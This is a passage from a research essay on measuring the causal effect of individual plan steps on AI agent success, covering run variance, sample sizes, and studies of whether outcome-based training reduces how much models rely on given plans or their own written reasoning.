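The environment also adds variation, for example when a website is slow or a test fails intermittently. The figure of 392 already allows for the greatest possible variation between independent runs that either succeed or fail. But random breakdowns can also make the effect smaller. If an outage makes 20% of runs fail regardless of the plan, a ten-point effect shrinks to eight points, and detecting it takes about 610 runs per version.

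Variation shared by all runs of a version is a more serious problem. If the researcher runs each version on a different day, and daily conditions shift the success rate by a standard deviation of five points, the smallest detectable change rises from 10 points to about 22. Adding runs on the same days would hardly help. Running all versions in random order under the same conditions avoids most of this.

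An agent can also act differently each time the environment is reset. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of the same model from identical starting states scored between 0 and 0.679. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even at a temperature of zero, the overall score on all 500 tasks had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs.

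### Comparing maps before and after training

Developers often train agents by rewarding only the final result, which gives an agent no direct reason to follow a plan if it can succeed another way. To check whether plans lose influence during training, researchers could measure each step's effect before training, at several points during it, and afterwards, using the same plans and replacement steps each time. If the effects of most steps shrink towards zero while the agent continues to succeed, the agent may no longer be relying on the plan.

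A higher success rate can produce the same pattern. Suppose that before training, the agent succeeds 70% of the time with the step "reproduce the bug" and 50% with a different step in its place. After training, the figures are 98% and 95%. The step's effect has fallen from 20 percentage points to 3, but "reproduce the bug" now prevents 60% of the failures that occur with the different step, compared with 40% before. Researchers should therefore include tasks that are still difficult after training.

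Training may also teach the agent to reproduce bugs without being instructed to. The words in the plan then have less effect, although the agent still follows them. They would also have less effect if the agent got better at recovering from poor plans. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking the action logs and by switching between two equally reasonable instructions, as Li and colleagues did. If the agent still follows whichever instruction it receives, the plan still controls what the agent does, even though removing the plan changes little.

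If the planner is also being trained, its plans may change too. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that learned to write one plan or compare two. Reinforcement learning then combined these methods, so the model wrote one plan, judged its predicted outcome and added another if the first seemed likely to fail. Comparing checkpoints on their own plans would mix changes in the plans with changes in how the executor uses them, so the plans and their replacements should stay the same across checkpoints.

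The comparison also requires many runs, because the change in a step's effect has twice the variance of the effect. Detecting a ten-point change in the effect takes about 784 runs per version, or nearly 11,000 in total for two maps of a six-step plan.

No published study appears to measure how much each step of a given plan matters before and after training on results alone. The closest study concerns reasoning that models write for themselves. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut its traces off at each token, forced an answer, and measured how far the probability of the final answer differed from its probability with the full trace. Averaged over the trace, this difference fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks.

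On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and was also unclear to another model, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. This supports the explanation that the model had learned to answer without relying on its written reasoning on those tasks. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added the influence measure to the reward, influence rose and accuracy stayed about the same, so the loss of influence wasn't inevitable.

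*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested given plans, but only as a whole. Before reinforcement learning, plans taken from human solutions made Qwen-2.5-Math-7B worse on four of five mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards, the model did about as well with the plans as without them, except on AIME 24, where they lowered its accuracy from 50.4% to 47.9% in the final version. The plans' effect shrank mainly because they did less harm. The model may have become better at carrying them out or at ignoring them, and comparing success rates with and without the whole plan can't show which.
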